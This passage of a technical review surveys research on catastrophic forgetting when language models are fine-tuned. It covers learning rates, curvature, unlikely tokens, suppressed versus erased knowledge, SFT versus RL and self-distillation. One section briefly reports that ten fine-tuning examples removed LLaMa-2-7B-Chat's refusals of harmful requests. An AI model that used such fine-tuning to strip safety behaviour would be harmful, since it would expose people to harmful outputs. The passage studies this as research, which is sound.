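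Higher learning rates also changed the models' internal activity more. Rofin and colleagues compared the main directions in which a layer's activations vary before and after fine-tuning. At the same training loss, the average angle between the two sets of directions was larger for higher learning rates, and most of the difference appeared early in training.

To find out why, they tested points along each of the first 100 training steps. The activations rotated roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, but the loss fell by less and less. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.10, while a step of size 2 lowers it by only 0.15 and rotates the activations twice as far. To lower the loss by 0.30, the model needs three small steps, with 3 units of rotation, or two large steps, with 4 units. Higher learning rates therefore cause more internal change for the same progress.

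They reproduced the effect in a toy model with 100 coefficients, each the product of two weights. The model started with coefficients that suited an old task and trained on a new task that needed only some of them. There were fewer training examples than coefficients, so many solutions fitted the data. All runs reached almost zero training loss, but those with higher learning rates erased more of the old coefficients that the new task did not use. The learning rate affects the solution here because the weights are multiplied. In the two-weight example, where the weights are added, every learning rate leads to the same solution.

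These comparisons hold training loss equal, not performance on new conversations. Rofin and colleagues say they therefore cannot recommend how to balance forgetting against performance on the new task.

### Catastrophic overtraining

If damage depends on curvature, some models should be more fragile than others before fine-tuning begins. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model more fragile. They took several checkpoints saved during OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same assistant conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test and about 2% worse on science questions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers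 call this catastrophic overtraining, but they did not find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To separate fragility from the details of fine-tuning, researchers pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate can compensate for the extra fragility, but sometimes only by limiting what the model learns from fine-tuning.

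Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also increases the damage from noise by at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma$, where $d$ is the network's width and $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.2, a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and adds 0.10 of damage. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01 and adds 0.02 of damage, so the network would do better after the noise if it had never learned that feature.

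Rofin and colleagues instead blame learning-rate decay during pretraining. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so a high rate keeps a model out of regions with very high curvature, or "sharpness". When developers lower the rate, this limit rises and the model can move into sharper regions, where a fine-tuning step of a given size does more damage.

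If a model trains for a long time at a constant learning rate, Springer and colleagues' account predicts that it will become steadily more fragile, while Rofin and colleagues' predicts little change until the rate falls. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B allow a test because their developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. In both models, sharpness stayed steady while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

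This is good evidence for the learning-rate account, but an attempt to show causation failed. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness fell slightly in both runs. The researchers suspect the runs were too short or that their different training data affected the result.

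Springer and colleagues' small models were more fragile when pretrained on more tokens. A difference in the final learning rate cannot explain this, because all of them finished pretraining at a rate of zero. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, which may have given sharpness more time to grow, so both processes could contribute.

### Target tokens that the model finds unlikely

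Another explanation, the unlikely-token hypothesis, is that most of the damage comes from learning to produce words that the model would rarely have chosen. Human-written answers often contain such words.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, noticed that models forgot less when trained on their own correct answers than on human-written ones. The models' answers also contained fewer unlikely tokens. To test whether this was the reason, they trained models on the human answers but left tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 out of the loss. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so this excluded tokens to which the model gave a probability below 40%, or about a fifth to a quarter of the text.

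Ordinary training on Python problems lowered Gemma 2 2B's scores on other tasks by an average of 38.2% of their original values. Training without the unlikely tokens raised them by 0.4%. But the control runs weaken the case for the hypothesis. Leaving out a random quarter of the tokens reduced the drop to 8.6%. Leaving out the most likely quarter, which keeps all the unlikely tokens and gives them more weight, reduced it to 7.9%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on removing unlikely tokens. The ordinary run may have been a bad one, since it also made the model worse at Python.

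A lower learning rate also removed most of the damage. Llama 3 8B lost 34.7% after ordinary training at a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, but only 1.6% at $10^{-7}$. Excluding unlikely tokens still worked better on the Python task, where it improved results by 3.2% at the higher rate, compared with 1.3% for ordinary training at the lower rate. But Wu and colleagues also list a run that improved by 2.2% with a weight change of 0, so differences of this size may be noise.

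Excluding unlikely tokens from training limits what the model can learn when those tokens contain the new information. Prashant and colleagues tried the method on their fictional authors, whose names and life stories the model could not have predicted. Accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 53.8%, and the model forgot nothing because it learned so little. On chemistry questions, where Llama-3-8B had already learned most of the vocabulary, the method nearly matched SFT's accuracy and caused 0.8 points of forgetting, compared with 9.6 for SFT.

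*MIXSD* (2026) describes a way to keep the new facts while removing unlikely phrasing. The original model writes the training answers, and each token comes from either a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer or, with probability $\lambda$, a copy that has not. The method discards an answer if it is still wrong after ten retries. The model then trains on the finished answers with ordinary SFT. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on a small set of facts about an invented world. The older tests cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge. "Very unlikely" means a probability below about 0.03%.

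| | SFT | MixSD, $\lambda=0.3$ | MixSD, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of new facts (%) | 100 | 94 | 89 |
| Average on older tests (%; 82.6 before) | 43.2 | 74.3 | 77.5 |
| Very unlikely tokens, share of text (%) | 27.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Very unlikely tokens, number | 572 | 1,492 | 2,339 |
| Squared distance moved by the weights | 28.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| Curvature ratio $R$ | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

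MixSD preserved much more of the older abilities, with a modest reduction in recall. The trade-off was less favourable on SimpleQA, a set of real factual questions, where SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 3.4% to 18.8% but MixSD raised it only to 10.5%.

The share of very unlikely tokens fell as the hypothesis predicts, but their number rose. The MixSD answers are much longer (the figures imply about 19 times as many tokens at $\lambda=0.3$), so the unlikely tokens make up a smaller part of each update. Training on longer answers may also have kept the model reasoning through problems, whatever the probability of each token. After SFT on these facts, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B used a short template with no reasoning to answer 96% of the questions in one mathematics test.

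The amount of forgetting after training on other datasets does not closely follow the share of unlikely tokens either. When Qwen3-4B trained on worked solutions to invented arithmetic operations, only 5.1% of the SFT tokens were very unlikely, compared with 27.7% for the invented facts. But the model lost 66 points on the older tests after training on the arithmetic and 39 after training on the facts. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this does not refute the hypothesis, but the share of unlikely tokens is not enough to predict forgetting.

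The study also tested whether the direction of the weight change matters more than its size. It estimated the curvature for each weight with the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients. The ratio $R$ is the curvature along the direction in which the weights moved, divided by the average curvature over all directions. In the two-weight example, $R$ is 1.98 for (1, 0), 1.00 for gradient descent and 0.02 for the least damaging solution. Across about 40 checkpoints for each of three model sizes, the correlation with forgetting was 0.56 to 0.82 for $R$ and 0.02 to 0.34 for squared distance.

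This supports the idea that direction matters, but it does not confirm the formula $\frac{1}{2}d^\top Hd$, which depends on both direction and distance. The formula's estimate of the damage is proportional to $R$ times the squared distance, which for the invented facts is about 28 for SFT and 44 for MixSD with $\lambda=0.3$. It therefore predicts more damage from MixSD, but MixSD caused far less than SFT. The Fisher estimate may be too crude because it ignores how weights interact, or the weights may have moved too far for a local approximation to hold.

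### Which explanations conflict

Several of these explanations can be true together. Curvature determines how much harm a given change in the weights does, while the learning rate and the training text help determine what that change is. Unlikely tokens could cause damage by pushing the weights in directions of high curvature, as *MIXSD* proposes. Damage from unlikely tokens would also fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting increases with how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task.

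Wu and colleagues argue that unlikely tokens do harm partly because they cause larger weight changes. In the MixSD experiment on invented facts, however, MixSD changed the weights more than SFT did, yet the model forgot much less. Wu and colleagues' own results also suggest that the size of the change is not the main cause. They used dropout and weight decay to make the weight change in ordinary training about as small as in training without unlikely tokens. Those runs still lost between 3.5% and 11.2% on other tasks, while the run without unlikely tokens lost nothing.

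Unlikely tokens seem to do most of their damage when the training steps are large, although it is disputed whether they are harmful in themselves. FINCH kept every token and matched SFT on the fictional authors with almost no forgetting. If unlikely tokens were harmful in themselves, a model trained this way should have forgotten a lot at any useful learning rate. The effect of step size would also explain why either removing the tokens or lowering the learning rate helped in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

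The learning-rate studies differ on when small steps matter. Rofin and colleagues' results support a low rate throughout, whereas FINCH raises the rate as the loss falls. Both approaches may work for the same reason, since Rofin and colleagues saw activations change fastest at the start of fine-tuning, when FINCH keeps its steps small. Running FINCH's learning rates in reverse order could test this explanation. If early steps do most of the damage, the reversed schedule should cause much more forgetting, even though its average learning rate is the same.

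## Testing whether a lost ability is erased or only suppressed

When fine-tuning lowers a model's score on an old task, the model may have lost the knowledge the task requires, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer use it. The score is the same in both cases, but the ability should be much easier to restore if the knowledge is still there.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. LLaMa-2-7B-Chat started with a safety score of 100% on a standard set of harmful requests. Training it on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant lowered the score to 0%. Training it next on ten other harmful requests, paired with the original model's refusals, raised the score to about 99%. It seems unlikely that ten examples destroyed the results of extensive safety training and ten more rebuilt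 them. But refusing is simple enough that a model with no safety training might also learn it from ten examples.

### Retraining on part of the old material

Zheng and colleagues ran a stricter test with facts about 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. A language model read statements about 100,000 of them and learned to answer questions about the same people. The researchers then trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

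At each checkpoint, the researchers retrained a copy of the model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, so a model that had lost them should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of the new training scored 96%, so nearly all the answers were still in the weights.

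Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given kind of question, and argue that the first steps of new training undo the alignment. Their recovery test used half of a very large set of questions, so it is better evidence that the answers survived than that recovering them takes little training.

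The test works only if the retraining material leaves out the answers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which studies deliberate removal of knowledge, for example, retrains on paragraphs about the removed topic that don't directly answer the test questions. Retraining a model that never had the ability also helps show how much of the improvement is new learning.

### Changing the prompt

If a model has an ability but doesn't use it, a different prompt may bring it out. In 2024 Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning biases a model's guess about which task a prompt calls for, so that it uses recently trained abilities where older ones are needed. Sun, Yang and colleagues wrote in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) that the evidence for this came from synthetic data and small transformers. They looked for this bias in larger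 models that had learned several language tasks in sequence. One model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was later trained to sort questions by topic. When asked about a pair of sentences, it answered with a topic, "Health and Wellness".

Sun and colleagues first gave the models the opening words of a correct explanation. This restored the old scores, but even Llama2-13B needed 40% of the explanation on one task, and anything beyond 20% could reveal the answer. They then added a meaningless string of characters, found by automatic search, to the unchanged instruction. On samples of 100 forgotten questions per task, the models answered more than 90% correctly.

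This evidence is weaker than the figure makes it look. The search ran separately for each question, and its target was either the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct explanation. These tasks have only a few possible answers, so the search might also make a model give the correct answer to a question it never learned to answer. Running the same search on questions the model got wrong before forgetting would show how often this happens.

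Some lost abilities return without any attempt to restore them. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama2-7b-chat on a series of tasks. Its score on a separate object-counting test fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3.5-9B's coding accuracy fell from 67.3% to 9.3% after training on calls to software tools, then rose to 61.3% after training on mathematics. They found that the fall happened because the model stopped writing code in the right format, but they did not investigate why accuracy rose again.

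Jiang and colleagues explain such losses with function vectors. A function vector represents a task as the sum of the average outputs of ten attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a transformer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes which task function a prompt activates and rarely overwrites the function itself. If so, steering might also restore a suppressed ability.

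### How long suppressed knowledge lasts

None of these experiments explains what eventually erases suppressed knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

Each sentence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, each of which is then replaced the same way, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol at each level can be replaced by any of six pairs, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so a program can work out exactly which rules produced a sentence.

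The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token in such sentences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only the remaining rules, so it had no new rules to learn.

Luo, Lee and colleagues used two probes. The generation probe has the model write 8,192 sentences and counts how often they use deleted rules, which is about half the time before fine-tuning. The representation probe takes a sentence $x$ and replaces one kept rule with a deleted synonym, giving $Rx$. It then compares the model's activations at the second-to-last token of each sentence:

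$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\big]$$

Here $\hat h$ is a list of $d$ activations, each rescaled to a common mean and spread. If the model treats the deleted rule as a synonym of the kept one, $q^R$ is close to 1. If it no longer does, $q^R$ falls towards its value when a different symbol replaces the original.

Deleted rules soon almost disappeared from the model's output. The lowest-level rules disappeared first, and the time this took grew as $m^{\ell/2}$, where $m$ is the number of rules kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the level. With three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. But $q^R$ stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the model could still read deleted rules that appeared earlier in a sentence and predict a permitted ending almost as well as possible.

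### Why the learning rate affects the two processes differently

The optimiser in this experiment, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the changes keep going in the same direction, the weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they go back and forth at random, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

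$$t \approx \frac{D}{\eta}\ \text{ for a steady push,} \qquad t \approx \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}\ \text{ for random movement.}$$

Across three learning rates $\eta$ from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$, the time to suppression was proportional to $1/\eta$ and the time until the representations decayed to $1/\eta^2$. Luo, Lee and colleagues conclude that the new data steadily push the model away from writing the deleted rules, while random differences between batches slowly degrade its representations of them. To check this, they changed the loss so that training stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed at the same rate.

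They also tried two ways of constraining the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero, $\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\theta$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The other method pulls the weights back towards their values before fine-tuning, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta)$. Both take effect over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 100,000 steps for $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Suppression is complete long before then, so neither method changed it much.

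| | Model stops writing deleted rules | Model stops recognising them |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | Proportional to $1/\eta$ | Proportional to $1/\eta^2$ |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 10 times as many steps | 100 times as many steps |
| Weight decay | Little effect | Happens sooner if the decay is strong enough |
| Pull towards the old weights | Little effect | Happens later, or not during the run |

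A lower learning rate therefore helps even when training continues until the output has changed by the same amount. At a tenth of the rate, this takes ten times as many steps, but the random movement is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2.

Prompts containing deleted rules did not make the same model write deleted rules again, even while its representations of them were intact, so a failed prompt is poor evidence of erasure. While the representations were intact, retraining on the full language restored rules above the lowest level much faster than training from scratch. Most of this advantage later disappeared. But retraining began to take longer before the representations decayed, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely. The speed of relearning therefore depends on both whether the knowledge survives and how strongly training has suppressed the ability.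 The relearning result comes from a single run.

### From an artificial language to English and French

Luo, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-weight model trained on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. To test whether it could still interpret French, they compared its activations for normal sentences with those for the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. After about 100 steps, the two sets of activations became much more alike, which suggests that the model was losing that ability.

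Retraining on both languages gave a similar result. A model taken from step 100 recovered French almost immediately, while models taken from step 1,000 or later needed nearly as long as one that had learned only English. The pattern held when French was the language kept, and when Turkish replaced French.

The second stage is slow only compared with the first. One hundred steps amount to about 3 million tokens of English, a thousandth of the pretraining text, so a fairly short fine-tuning run could pass the point where recovery is easy. However, this model was very small, and fine-tuning removed half of what it had trained on. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to use one code-formatting style, and found a similar separation only in limited cases. Their main experiments taught the models no new rules, so the time scales may differ when fine-tuning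 adds knowledge.

### Equally low scores that recover differently

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that the learning rate had a large effect in a bigger model, Yi-6B, which has 6 billion weights. They deliberately made the model lose knowledge by training it to raise its loss on selected text. After 100 such removals, they briefly retrained it on the removed text. The table gives accuracy in per cent before removal, after removal and after retraining.

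| Learning rate | Removed material | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

The recovery on the removed material could be new learning, since the model retrained on that text. The last column is better evidence of suppression, because at the two lower rates accuracy also recovered on material that was not in the retraining data.

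All three models looked ruined before retraining, but their activations had moved by very different amounts. Xu and colleagues measured an average shift, along the activations' two main directions of variation, of about 10 at the lowest rate, 12 at the middle rate and 133 at the highest. Changed prompts and worked examples did not restore models in the collapsed but recoverable state, so a failed prompt does not prove that an ability has been erased. A failed probe doesn't prove it either, since stronger probes still found traces of a feature that training had suppressed in the small network studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026).

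### Recovery by self-distillation

The owner of a model that has lost an ability may care more about restoring it than about whether it was erased or suppressed. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and then on tool calls. The tool-call training lowered its science accuracy from 60.0% to 37.9%. To restore the lost accuracy, they used on-policy distillation on science questions, with an earlier version of the model as the teacher.

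Science accuracy rose to 61.5% and tool accuracy stayed at about 65% when the original model was the teacher. When the science-trained version was the teacher instead, science accuracy reached 65.5%, but tool accuracy fell from 64.9% to 57.7%.

They compared self-distillation with other methods on Qwen3.5-9B, averaging three runs:

| Repair method | Science (%) | Tool calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 67.7 |
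| Self-distillation | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| SFT with LoRA | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Distillation with forward KL | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| Replay of science and tool data | 66.2 | 66.3 |

SFT restored as much science accuracy as self-distillation, and replay restored more. The tool scores differ by only about two questions out of 97. All the methods retrained the model on science questions, and three of them ended above the 60.8% it scored before forgetting. Those three must have taught the model something new, so we can't tell from these results how much of the old ability had survived.

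Self-distillation was clearly safer than SFT in one longer experiment, which trained all the weights on four tasks in turn. When the researchers tried to restore tool use with SFT, tool accuracy fell from 70.1% to 56.7% and coding accuracy from 58.7% to zero. With self-distillation, tool accuracy ended at 71.1% and coding accuracy at 58.0%. SFT caused no such damage when the tasks came in the opposite order and the researchers tried to restore science ability instead.

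The researchers also compared last-layer activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. After forgetting, the Qwen3.5-9B models scored about 0.98 against the teacher, which is consistent with suppression. But when the researchers penalised similarity during repair, which lowered the score to 0.14, science accuracy rose by 2.9 points, compared with 6.5 without the penalty. A model can therefore regain some of an ability even when its activations are very different from the teacher's.

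### Attention heads after SFT and RL

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the damage in individual attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and with RL. In each version, they searched for a circuit, a small set of heads that accounts for the model's answers to chemistry questions. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. This is the share of those heads that remained in the circuit:

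| | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| RL | 69.8% | 72.5% |

They also report that the RL model kept more of its earlier abilities. However, RL started from a model that had already been through SFT, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. The study covers one model and examines only attention heads. They also identified the circuits on the new task, so the overlap doesn't directly measure what happened to the components behind older abilities.

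A head that drops out of the circuit no longer matters for these answers, but it may still work. The rise from 69.8% to 72.5% under RL means that some heads returned to the circuit. Suppression could explain their return, but so could noise in the search.

Measured by KL divergence, the RL model's output probabilities had moved further from the original model's than the SFT model's had. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as evidence that KL may not reliably predict forgetting. Their result doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they define their KL measure on tests of older abilities, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task.

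### Which losses are cheap to repair

The easiest losses to repair are probably those in which a model uses the wrong format or mistakes one task for another, especially after short training at a low learning rate. Long training on narrow data is more likely to erase knowledge, particularly with a high learning rate or strong weight decay. To check whether the knowledge survived, someone can retrain a copy of the damaged model on half of the old questions and test it on the rest. If the copy improves much faster than a model that never had the ability, much of the knowledge probably survived. The old checkpoint is also worth keeping because it can serve as a teacher during repair.

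For the user of a deployed model, suppressed knowledge is as unavailable as erased knowledge. Someone who asked Zheng and colleagues' model for a birthday would usually have got a wrong answer, even though the right one was still in the weights. Users generally can't retrain the model, and Sun and colleagues' suffixes wouldn't help them, because the search for a suffix starts from the correct answer or part of its explanation.

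## Choosing between demonstrations and the model's own outputs

Someone teaching a model a new task usually has either demonstrations, which suit SFT, or a way to check answers, which suits RL. Several studies from 2025 and early 2026 concluded that the choice between SFT and RL largely determines how much the model forgets. They argued that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy and pulls the model towards text from another source, while on-policy training only adjusts what the model already tends to write. Later in 2026, Joshi and colleagues reran several of these experiments and found that much of the forgetting disappeared when they changed SFT's learning rate and batch size.

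### RL and SFT at the same new-task accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls. The SFT demonstrations for mathematics and chemistry were correct answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The RL runs used GRPO with a correctness reward but without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so any tendency to stay close to it had to come from the training itself.

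With RL, the average score on six older tests hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, the average fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. When the new task was chemistry or tool calls, SFT preserved some of the older abilities at moderate new-task accuracy, but they declined quickly as it approached its best scores. The same difference between RL and SFT appeared when a robot-control model that could already open and close drawers learned to pick up a can.

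RL differs from SFT in two ways: it trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. To find out which difference matters, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns from right answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Text from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The source of the training text therefore mattered, but training on wrong answers made little difference.

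### The KL law

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. The best was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\ \text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Testing this required hundreds of training runs, so the experiment used a small network that had learned a little about handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The network was then trained further on the digits alone, to tell even ones from odd ones. It could answer with any digit of the right parity, so each image had several right answers, like most questions put to a language model. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing ($R^2 = 0.96$). RL and two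 versions of SFT with different labels all fell on the same curve. In the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

The researchers also used the small network to test whether the KL divergence causes the forgetting. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's probabilities. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than RL did. This is strong evidence that off-policy training is not harmful in itself, at least in this network. Nobody can calculate the equivalent distribution for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers.

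### How two perfect models can differ in KL

Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, right answer A with probability 0.4 and right answer B with probability 0.1. Training could produce any of three models that are always right. The last column gives $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Model | Wrong | A | B | KL from the original |
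|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keeps both right answers in proportion | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Always gives A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always gives B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Keeping both answers in their original proportions gives a divergence of $0.8\ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1) = \ln 2$. If every demonstration uses B, SFT moves the model more than three times as far as the task requires. Karan, Chen and Du (2026) prove in *Finetuning with Sampling* that keeping the correct answers in their original proportions always gives the lowest divergence. That minimum is $-\ln$ of the original model's total probability of answering correctly, here $-\ln 0.5$.

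RL tends to find solutions with low divergence because it starts from the model's own answers. If the model writes ten answers, about five will be wrong, four will be the correct answer A and one will be the correct answer B. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A and B in their original ratio. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training converges to the model with the lowest divergence among those that are always right, provided that the model fully fits the remaining answers in every round and some further conditions hold.

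They acknowledge that neural networks generally violate one of these conditions. Ordinary gradient steps also do not fully fit the remaining answers. If the model has a separate logit for each answer, a step raises the logit of a right answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. A's lead over B therefore grows, and with long training the model drifts towards always giving A. The divergence is then 0.92 nats, still much less than 2.30.

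The table and the proof use $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, whereas the forgetting law uses $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. In the law's direction, the divergence is infinite for all three trained models, because they give zero probability to a wrong answer that the original model gives half the time. Real models never reach zero. If the trained models give each answer they avoid a 1% probability, the law's divergence is about 1.6 nats for the model that keeps both right answers and 3.2 nats for the one that always gives B, so the ranking is the same as in the other direction. In the small network, the divergence also predicted forgetting well in both directions, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 in the law's direction and 0.93 in the other.

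### How fresh the model's own answers must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap between SFT and RL in four Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model separately on instruction following, general knowledge from MMLU, and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The SFT demonstrations were correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table gives gain and loss in points for Llama 3.1 8B. A negative loss means that the older abilities improved.

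| New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that does not calculate GRPO's advantages. Models trained with it learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little on two of the three tasks, so the advantages probably do not protect existing abilities. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection comes mainly from on-policy data.

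RL corresponds to minimising reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, so it might be expected to abandon old abilities in favour of new ones. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, reverse KL did forget more than forward KL, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old distribution compared with 0.64 at the same gain. But when the model had two peaks, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while forward KL took 0.12 from the old one. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-peaked case. Even then, RL began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

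They also tested how recent the model's own answers need to be. In "Self-SFT", the original model writes answers once, and training uses the correct ones. In "Iterative-SFT", the current model writes a new set at the start of each pass through the data. Iterative-SFT was about as accurate as ordinary SFT or better, with little or no forgetting, but Self-SFT caused a lot of forgetting. Generating new answers once per pass takes far less compute than generating them at every step, as RL does.

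The Self-SFT result is hard to explain by the training data's distance from the model, because the data consists of the original model's own correct answers in their original proportions, which is the ideal target in the example above. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on older tests after Self-SFT on general knowledge, compared with 28.9 after ordinary SFT and 0.3 after GRPO. Its KL divergence from the original model was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. The model may have memorised the limited set of sampled answers, or the learning rate of $10^{-4}$ may have been too high. Chen and colleagues also tried Self-SFT at $10^{-5}$, which reduced forgetting but never reached the same accuracy, even after ten passes, and they show no results for rates in between.

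In the two smallest models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on general knowledge with ordinary SFT produced about three times the divergence of Self-SFT (9.2 against 3.0) but slightly less forgetting (11.9 points against 14.0). In these experiments, the KL law therefore distinguishes RL from SFT well but does not reliably predict which kind of SFT causes more forgetting.

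### How self-distillation fine-tuning works

RL needs a way to score answers, and many tasks come only with demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced SDFT to train on-policy from demonstrations. It relies on a model's ability to do a task better after seeing an example in its prompt. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student, which is the model in training, sees only the question $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
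2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the question and a demonstration $c$. Its prompt presents $c$ as an example response and asks for a response of its own.
3. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position. It does not write an answer.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
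5. The teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the student's: $\phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\phi + \alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05.

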